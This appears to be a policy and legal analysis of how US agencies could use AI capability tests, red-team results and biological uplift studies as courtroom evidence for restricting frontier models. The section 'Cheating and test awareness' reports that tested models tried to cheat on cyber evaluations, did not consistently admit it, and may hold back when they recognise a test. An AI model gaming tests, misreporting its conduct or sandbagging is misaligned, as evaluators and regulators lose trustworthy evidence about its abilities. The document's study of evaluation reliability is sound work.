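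Five justices voted against the new limit. Justice Stevens, joined by three others, wrote that the statute required OSHA first to find that the existing limit left workers at significant risk, and that OSHA had not done so. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had handed over too much of its power.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Stevens did not set a threshold, although lawyers sometimes treat the second figure as one. He left the agency to judge risks between the two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. Only two other justices supported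 that part of his opinion.

In the same part, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. The agency has to show that a significant risk probably exists, not that a worker will probably get cancer, and a risk of one in a thousand may be significant. He added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions and risk protecting people too much, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

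For AI, the closest parallel to the low-dose problem is the difference between a model tested without safeguards and the product on sale. An agency might argue that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks with its safeguards off, and presume that it is also dangerous with them on unless OpenAI proves otherwise. That presumption would closely resemble OSHA's policy, and it would probably fail under a statute that puts the burden of proof on the agency. Evidence of how often attackers get past the safeguards would supply the missing proof, even if it was only a rough range. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

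### Precise estimates need precise data

An agency that produces an estimate can still lose because the data behind it are poor, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did in the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). In 1982 the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools because it gives off formaldehyde gas. The Commission found an unreasonable risk of both cancer and irritation, and the Consumer Product Safety Act required substantial evidence for each finding.

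The cancer evidence came mainly from one experiment. Researchers exposed 240 rats to formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week, at an average of 14.3 parts per million. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. That exposure was nearly 180 times the average level in insulated homes over nine years, which the Commission estimated at 0.08 parts per million. The Commission used a computer model called Global 79 to extrapolate from the rat data to the level in homes. The model predicted that someone who spent 16 hours a day in such a home for nine years would face an added cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

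The court overturned the ban because it found the data too weak for a prediction that exact. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," wrote Chief Judge Clark. The Commission had measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, but these were not a random sample, since residents of 827 of them had already complained. Its laboratory tests used only nine wall panels, which had sat under black plastic in an open carport. The rats had sometimes breathed concentrations far above the average, at one point a nearly lethal 32.4 parts per million.

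The industry had eleven studies covering 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark did not think this proved formaldehyde safe, because studies of that size would probably miss a risk of about one in 20,000. Similarly, if an AI company pointed to a few months without a serious attack, that would not be much evidence of safety if such attacks were rare.

The EPA had avoided part of this trouble in the lead case. It first used an equation to predict a person's blood lead from the lead in the air around them, but dropped it after the companies criticised its assumptions, and made more modest claims. Failing to quantify a risk can also undermine an agency's case. The Fifth Circuit rejected the Commission's finding about irritation because the Commission had not quantified the risk at the levels in people's homes. It had only an expert committee's statement that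 somewhat less than 20% of people might react at 0.25 parts per million. Most of the homes had lower levels than that, and the statement didn't indicate how severe the reactions would be. The court held that the agency must predict how likely an injury is, "at least in general terms".

An agency applying both parts of this decision to GPT-6.2 Astra could cite the Zero Energy runs as good evidence that the model can break into a network of that kind. The runs would be very poor evidence for a forecast that the model will cause, say, 300 additional thefts of hospital records a year. The agency would still need a rough estimate of how likely such thefts are, so that it could weigh the risk against the costs of a restriction. A broad range with a clear explanation would be easier to defend than one exact figure.

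Clark's reasoning is partly open to criticism. He wrote that 20 more or 20 fewer rats with cancer would have changed the prediction drastically, but a difference of 20 rats would only have moved the cancer rate from 43% to 51% or 35%. Extrapolating from 14.3 parts per million down to 0.08 introduced far more uncertainty. The CPSC asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the rat study exceeded the federal guidelines for identifying human carcinogens, that a New York University study supported it, and that the law did not require precise estimates of cancer. These arguments did not save the ban. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, Solicitor General Rex Lee decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, but wrote that he did not disagree with the merits of the ban.

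In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans. That does not show that the foam in people's walls was dangerous, since the risk depends on the amount, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission was right to suspect the chemical even though it lost in the Fifth Circuit. The same court overturned an asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Other courts may be less strict, so a company challenging an AI restriction under the Consumer Product Safety Act would have good reason to file in the Fifth Circuit if it could.

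### Assumptions and missing data

Sometimes an agency has to make an assumption about something nobody can measure. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed one such assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to account for waste that would stay dangerous for a very long time. When licensing power plants, the Commission assumed that certain long-lived wastes would never leak once sealed underground in salt.

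The agency admitted that this might be wrong, because water could get in through a fault, after a meteor strike or if someone dug into the site. Its staff estimated that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that faulting at one possible site in New Mexico would occur once in 25 billion years. The agency called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

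The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. The agency had made the assumption only for a limited purpose, and had balanced it with pessimistic ones, such as that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. It was also making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be at its most deferential. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its power plants, so the decision shows only that the forecast was reasonable when the agency made it.

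An agency regulating AI might similarly assume that a determined attacker will get past a model's safeguards within a few months. On this reasoning, a court might accept the assumption if the agency explained its basis, admitted what could make it wrong and used it only for what it could support. But the same deference would protect an agency that assumed the safeguards would hold and took no action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was defending a decision to allow an activity, and the environmental statute required it to consider and disclose the risks, but not to prove that anything was dangerous.

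The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned a regulatory decision made with little data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many broadcast stations one company can own in a local market. In 2017 it repealed two of its ownership rules and loosened a third, after concluding that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. An appeals court threw out the changes. The FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence about their likely effect on ownership by women and minorities, but it had little. Two studies from an advocacy group suggested that earlier changes had reduced such ownership, but neither estimated what the new changes would do.

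The justices unanimously sided with the FCC. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, explains that federal law did not require the agency to conduct its own empirical or statistical studies before acting, and that the agency had fairly interpreted the limited evidence it had. By analogy, an agency could rely on tests by the AI Security Institute, or by the company itself, without building its own laboratory. It would be wise for the agency to publicly invite better data, because a company that kept its results private would then have a weak basis for complaining that the agency had too little evidence.

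An agency may have no general duty to run a study and still lose because it lacks the evidence a study would have provided. The FCC's decision had to pass only arbitrary-and-capricious review, and its statute required it to repeal rules that no longer served the public interest. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, needed substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk to ban foam insulation, and the court counted its failure to test randomly chosen homes against it.

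### Objections the agency has to answer

Good technical work will not protect an agency that ignores a serious objection. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a part of the Clean Air Act that limits the pollution states send to states downwind. The EPA imposed a plan on 23 states, and based its requirements for factories and power plants on which pollution controls would be most cost-effective across the whole group. Courts in other cases then temporarily removed 12 of the states from the plan, which together accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

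Commenters on the proposal had warned that the calculations might change if some states dropped out. The EPA responded that the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states, but it did not explain why the same controls would still make sense for them. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because it found that the EPA would probably lose on this point. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought that nobody had raised the objection clearly and that the number of states probably made no difference, since the EPA had used national data about each industry. The ruling was only preliminary, but it shows that one missing explanation can be enough to suspend a plan, even though the majority did not question the EPA's science about ozone.

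An agency that proposed to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra would know some of the objections in advance, such as the missing security team and the setup error on Zero Energy. OpenAI might add that it had changed the safeguards since the test, or that customers could switch to a rival model with the same abilities. If a court followed *Ohio*, the agency would need a reasoned answer to each objection, though not necessarily one that satisfied OpenAI. The objection about rival models is closest to the one in *Ohio*, because a restriction that made sense for every leading model might achieve little if it ended up covering only one.

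The law limits how much an agency must investigate. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The board's environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court rejected it for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how much such a report should cover and in what detail. The board did not have to study the effects of separate projects that other people might build.

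*Seven County* would give an AI company only a weak argument that an attack by one of its customers is also someone else's project, because the case was about what an agency has to study before it approves something. An agency can consider what other people will do with a product if its statute makes that relevant, as a law about likely injury to consumers usually will. The case would be more useful to an agency accused of stopping its tests too early. The agency could reply that there is always another test to run, and that deciding when to stop is part of its job. Courts often defer to agencies even more on national security.

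### How far the comparison with toxicology holds

To estimate the danger of a chemical, toxicologists mainly need to know how often a given dose makes people or animals ill (the dose-response relationship) and how much of the chemical people take in (exposure). The Fifth Circuit thought the Commission's evidence on both was inadequate, but everyone in the case agreed on what to measure, and a part per million was the same concentration in a rat's cage as in a bedroom.

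AI testing has no such unit. The closest thing to a dose might be the strength of a network's defences, since testers can build a series of simulated networks and record how a model's success rate falls as the networks get harder to attack. But testers have no accepted way to place a typical hospital's network in that series. Exposure would be something like the number of people who try to misuse the model, multiplied by the share who get past its safeguards. The company may be able to estimate this from its usage records, but an agency usually cannot.

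Unlike laboratory rats, people who misuse a model also change their methods. If testers find that one harmful request in a thousand gets through, that figure may be useless the day after someone publishes a working jailbreak, and wrong again a week later, when the company has blocked it. Formaldehyde levels in an insulated house were much easier to predict because they were highest in the first months and then fell over several years.

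This difference also affects what counts as a fair sample. The court wanted measurements from randomly selected homes because the Commission had set out to estimate the risk in an average home. The average user matters much less for hacking, because one skilled attacker who gets past the safeguards can harm thousands of people. An agency could therefore defend a red-team finding even though the experts who looked for weaknesses were not a random sample of users. But it would have to present the finding as evidence of what a determined attacker can do, not as an estimate of how often the public would succeed.

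AI companies also replace their models so quickly that a three-year study of one model might finish after the company had stopped selling it. The EPA took nearly three years to go from its first notice about leaded petrol to a final rule, and the Commission spent six years on foam insulation, but petrol and insulation changed little in that time. An agency could cite *Ethyl* to argue that waiting for certainty often means acting only after the harm, but a company could reply that the agency had tested a product that no longer existed. The agency's case would be stronger if it studied an ability that later models were likely to share and had some evidence that they did.

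AI testers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can test the model itself and repeat the test cheaply, while the Commission had to infer the risk to people from studies of rats. The D.C. Circuit tolerated gaps in the EPA's evidence partly because the agency could not ethically poison people with lead, and because nobody in the country was free of lead and could serve as a comparison. Similar limits apply to uplift studies of biological weapons, since researchers cannot let volunteers make a dangerous virus, but they hardly apply to tests on a simulated computer network. An agency that relied only on network tests with the model's safeguards off would struggle to explain why it had not also run them with the safeguards on.

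## Capability tests as proof of what a model can do

Rerunning the Zero Energy test with GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on would fill only one of the gaps between a test score and a legal finding of risk. An agency usually has to establish seven facts to base that finding on a test score, and most of them need a different kind of evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
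| The model completed the test task | Logs of the runs |
| The test task stands for the real one | A comparison of the simulated network with real ones |
| The version on sale has the same ability | Tests of the released version |
| Users can reach the ability through the safeguards | Red-team findings, the company's usage records |
| The ability adds to what existing tools allow | Uplift studies, tests of rival models |
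| Someone will use it to do harm | Intelligence, crime reports, past incidents |
| The harm is of a kind the statute covers | Evidence about victims, such as hospitals that lost their systems |

A capability test can prove directly that the model completed the task. If the testers designed it well, it is also good evidence that the model could do something similar in the real world. If they also tested the version on sale, it is good evidence that the product could do so too. The test cannot show who will misuse the model or what damage they will do.

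If an agency were 90% sure of each of the seven facts, and the facts were independent, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. The facts are not really independent, though, since a model that passes a very hard test is more likely to offer attackers something new. The combined doubt would matter most where the agency had to show that an injury was likely, as the FTC might. Under a statute that requires only a risk, a small chance of grave harm may be enough, as it was in *Ethyl*.

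### What the simulated network stands for

The 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April 2026 is a useful example because the testers clearly explained its limits. The simulation, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

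The network had no defenders or security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. An agency could still use the result if it limited its claim to similarly undefended networks. The test would be good evidence in a case about small clinics with poor security, but weak evidence in a case about banks.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to justify their choice of tasks. An agency would want that justification in writing before it acted, because a court will not accept reasons the agency thought of later.

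Barnett and Thiergart point out that a failed test is reassuring only if any model that could do the harmful task could also do the test task. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

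### Effort, leaks and versions

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. On The Last Ones, AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, but without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate its measure. An agency can therefore rely on the capped scores more safely to justify a restriction than to justify doing nothing, because a model may be much more capable than its capped score suggests.

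Testers can also try too hard, adjusting their prompts until the model does well on one set of questions. NAAIMES lists reporting results on the same questions used for tuning among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting scores only on the rest.

The model may also have seen the questions during training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) dealt with this by adding a private test. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had rated the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On problems that CAISI had written and kept private, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so the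 wider gap does not prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems. But Z.ai could not have trained the model on the private ones, so the private result is safer to cite. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, has since started a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Even the model's name may not identify the version that was tested. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. An agency citing such a test would need the company to confirm that the released version was at least as capable, or would have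 to repeat the test on that version.

Independent testing is easier with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

### Cheating and test awareness

Sometimes a model passes a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules of its cyber tests some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

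These were attempts to cheat, and the value of a published result depends mostly on whether anyone checked for them. AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts, because models did not consistently admit what they had done. An agency should therefore find out who reviewed the transcripts and what they were looking for, since a company's lawyers certainly will.

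Models may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign of this, but notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. If a model holds back, its failure is poor evidence that it lacks the ability, though a genuine success still shows that it has the ability.

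### What ten runs can prove

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 do not mean that it would succeed 30% of the time over many more attempts. To see which success rates fit the result, statisticians look for the lowest rate, *p*, at which 3 or more successes would still happen 2.5% of the time:

1 − [(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸] = 0.025

The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 7%. The upper bound, the rate at which 3 or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, is about 65%. Both bounds assume that the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed. By the same method, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy give a range of about 74% to 100%.

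Intervals this wide make small comparisons unreliable. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview doubled the score on The Last Ones from 3 to 6. But if both versions had a success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The new successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the model had improved. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as 2 in 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. The difference is statistically trivial, but an agency would have to know which figure it was citing and why.

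The width matters much less if the agency claims only that the model can carry out the attack, because three genuine successes prove that. The width may not matter much when judging the danger either. At a success rate of 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of getting in at least once, though a real company might notice the failed attempts.

More runs would narrow the interval, but they would all be on the same simulated network. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on statistics for AI testing, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates for the wider set are less certain because the testers could have picked other questions. Two models may differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider set. The Last Ones is a single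 network, so even a thousand more runs on it would leave the agency just as unsure of the model's success rate on other networks.

Suppose a different model attempts an attack 60 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

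### Presence and absence

Those 3,000 failures would still apply only to the prompts, tools and token limits that the testers used, and someone else might find a better method the next day. But one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if testers would wrongly report a success for an incapable model 5% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 20. A run of failures hardly changes the odds that some method would work.

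Researchers broadly agree that tests are bad at proving that a model lacks a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart's follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), lists the inability to set upper bounds on capability as a basic limit of evaluations. Published claims of absence also often rest on too few runs. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

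Kaur nevertheless defends clean results when the question is how often a model does something harmful. Suppose testers try 520 prompts to find out whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. A clean result, with no harmful answers, would be stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single harmful answer would be for either. If the rates in question were 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result would only multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Clean results are therefore much less useful to an agency worried about rare disasters than to one worried about everyday failures.

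Failures are also informative when a model is clearly far from being dangerous. AISI considers a well-documented argument from inability good enough for models with low capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. In the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, for example, UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was much weaker than those models at the time, but it would not justify a finding that nobody could ever get such an attack out of it.

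Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was similarly careful in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities its testers observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An agency that cites this conclusion should keep the word "observed".

All this helps an agency that wants to restrict a model. The statute will usually make the agency prove the danger, and evaluators are best at producing proof that a model can do something. The position is reversed if a law makes the company prove that its model is safe, as a licensing scheme might. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on what a model will do. A developer making a safety case needs that upper bound,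 but a lower bound can be enough for a regulator who wants a restriction.

This helps and hurts companies less than they might expect, because under most of the US statutes that could apply, OpenAI would not have to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra was incapable of anything. It could accept the Zero Energy result and argue that its safeguards work, or that attackers already have equally good tools. Officials who want to lift a restriction because new tests found nothing are in the most awkward position, since they may have to explain why they trust a negative result.

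### Official guidance and CAISI's own reports

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that software can score, and CAISI acknowledges that these cannot meet every objective. NAAIMES based its July guidance partly on this draft, but left out red-team tests, uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. The July guidance therefore gives only limited help to an agency that uses results from The Last Ones to argue that a model poses a statutory risk.

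The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, an earlier NIST document, deals more directly with misuse. It was open for comment until March 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page. CSIS says the draft's approach resembles its own advice that testers should name the attacker they have in mind and ask what that attacker could already do without the model.

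NIST's guidance is voluntary, so departing from it does not by itself make a test unlawful. But a company would cite any departure as a sign of poor work. The Commerce Department would be especially vulnerable to this argument because NIST is part of the department. If it restricted a model based on a test that did not follow NIST's guidance, a court applying the usual standard of review might well expect an explanation.

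CAISI's published evaluations mostly compare models with each other. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading US ones. In July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The word resembles the civil standard of proof, but here it applies only to the model's rank, and the most capable open-weight model could still be harmless. Rankings are more useful for showing what a model adds to the tools already available.

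The GLM-5.2 report is stronger evidence than a ranking alone because CAISI also tested safeguards. It measured the US models' abilities with their system-level safeguards disabled, then tested safeguards separately in the configuration the public gets. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to build working exploits. This is evidence that an ordinary user could reach the abilities the report measured.

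An opponent could still question whether the scores are consistent. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the browser-flaw test, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same test. A difference in setup or scoring may explain this, and neither figure changes the overall conclusion, but an agency that used both would need to know why they differ.

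### A checklist for relying on a result

A non-specialist agency official needs a way to tell whether a published result contains enough information to rely on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. The table applies the standard's six headings to AISI's April post about Mythos Preview and The Last Ones.

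| STREAM heading | What the report should state | AISI's post on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, and which results would show that the ability is present or absent | Describes the attack; sets no threshold |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of tasks, and how graders scored them | One network with 32 steps; counts the steps completed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used | Names the model but not the checkpoint; gives the token limit; does not mention safeguards |
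| Performance | Typical scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | 3 successes in 10 and an average of 22 steps; shows the spread between runs but no confidence interval |
| Baseline | How people, or some other comparison, performed | An estimate of 20 hours for a person; scores for other models |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, and any disagreement about it | A narrow conclusion with its limits; no conditions that would disprove it |

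The agency should ask AISI about each of these gaps before relying on the result. The missing details about the checkpoint and safeguards are the most urgent, because without them the agency cannot connect the score to any product that a customer can buy. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, which can then confirm in the report that it has seen the detail. The gaps are not necessarily flaws in the test, since AISI was writing a short blog post and published more about the network in a separate paper.

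STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a badly chosen task, while a low score may only mean that a rigorous test was written up in a hurry. The agency would still need someone with technical knowledge to read the transcripts and judge whether the model did what its test score implies.

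## Uplift studies as proof of added danger

Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have, which capability tests do not. Researchers usually split people into two groups at random, give only one group the model and set both groups the same task. No other evidence about AI models comes as close to what lawyers mean by causation. In an ordinary injury case, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Similarly, the results of the group without the model provide an estimate of what would have happened without it.

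That estimate is an average. Suppose 10 in 100 people complete a task with the model and 5 in 100 complete it without. About half of the successes with the model would probably have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. Some US courts have applied this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. They asked whether a product more than doubled the risk before accepting that it probably caused a particular person's illness. An agency that restricts a model does not have to trace a particular attack to it. However, an uplift study, like a capability test, does not show who would attempt an attack.

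The agency also has to identify what improved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats "uplift" as too vague to be the main name for these studies, because the word does not specify the design, the quantity measured or even the direction of the effect. An agency that cites "2.5 times uplift" in an order should state who got better, at what, and compared with which other tools.

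### How researchers run a study

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public laboratory trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups.

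The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and every AI tool they knew of. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Any difference between the groups was therefore the effect of adding AI to the ordinary internet. The trial could not show how much one company's model added beyond what another's already provided.

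Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks.

The staff who scored the results did not know who had used AI. Two couriers collected the samples, and the researchers mixed the groups' samples together before measuring them. The participants, however, knew which group they were in. As the weeks passed, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, and those using it became less sure that it was helping.

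Most uplift studies are much shorter and end with a written plan, so the result depends on experts' judgement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon dealt with this in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model, and another expert stepped in when the scores were too far apart.

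### What the studies have found

The early studies found little evidence of added danger. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Its researchers asked 15 teams of three to plan such an attack, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would produce at least as large a gap between teams with and without them 64% of the time.

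Walsh thought RAND's conclusion might be too broad for a study that measured only planning. RAND also added a team with a lot of experience using language models, and that team's average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. A team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and sessions lasted up to five hours. Average accuracy scores, on a ten-point scale, were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public one, so the study cannot show whether expertise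 or the missing safeguards explained the biologists' larger gain.

OpenAI had tested many outcomes separately. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so researchers often apply a correction that makes each test stricter. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have needed no correction. Critics objected to the correction. A company and an agency could easily have the same argument in court, so researchers have good reason to choose one main outcome before they see any data.

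Anthropic's 2025 trial showed a larger effect with fewer participants. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's published report on the model, describes groups of 8–10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, and the group using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times as much. All participants made critical mistakes. The account of the trial does not define the ±13 points. If they are the standard deviation of individual scores, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, but if they are the standard error of each average, it is borderline.

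Anthropic's analysis treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's result was below the lower figure, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards and released the model with them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional". A company may take precautions on evidence it finds inconclusive, so an agency that cited the decision as an admission that the model was dangerous would overstate what Anthropic said.

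The laboratory trial gave a less alarming result. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the control group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Yet some of the models did extremely well on written tests. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). An agency therefore cannot assume that a model with a high test score will greatly help novices in the laboratory.

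The trial did find some signs that AI helped. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect was much clearer on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and sometimes beat experts. The models did better still when working alone, so the novices were evidently not getting everything they could from them.

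Amazon's study was larger, with 527 participants. Gupta and colleagues required the improvement to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Experts judged the model's instructions to be expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so good instructions did not always produce a measurably better plan.

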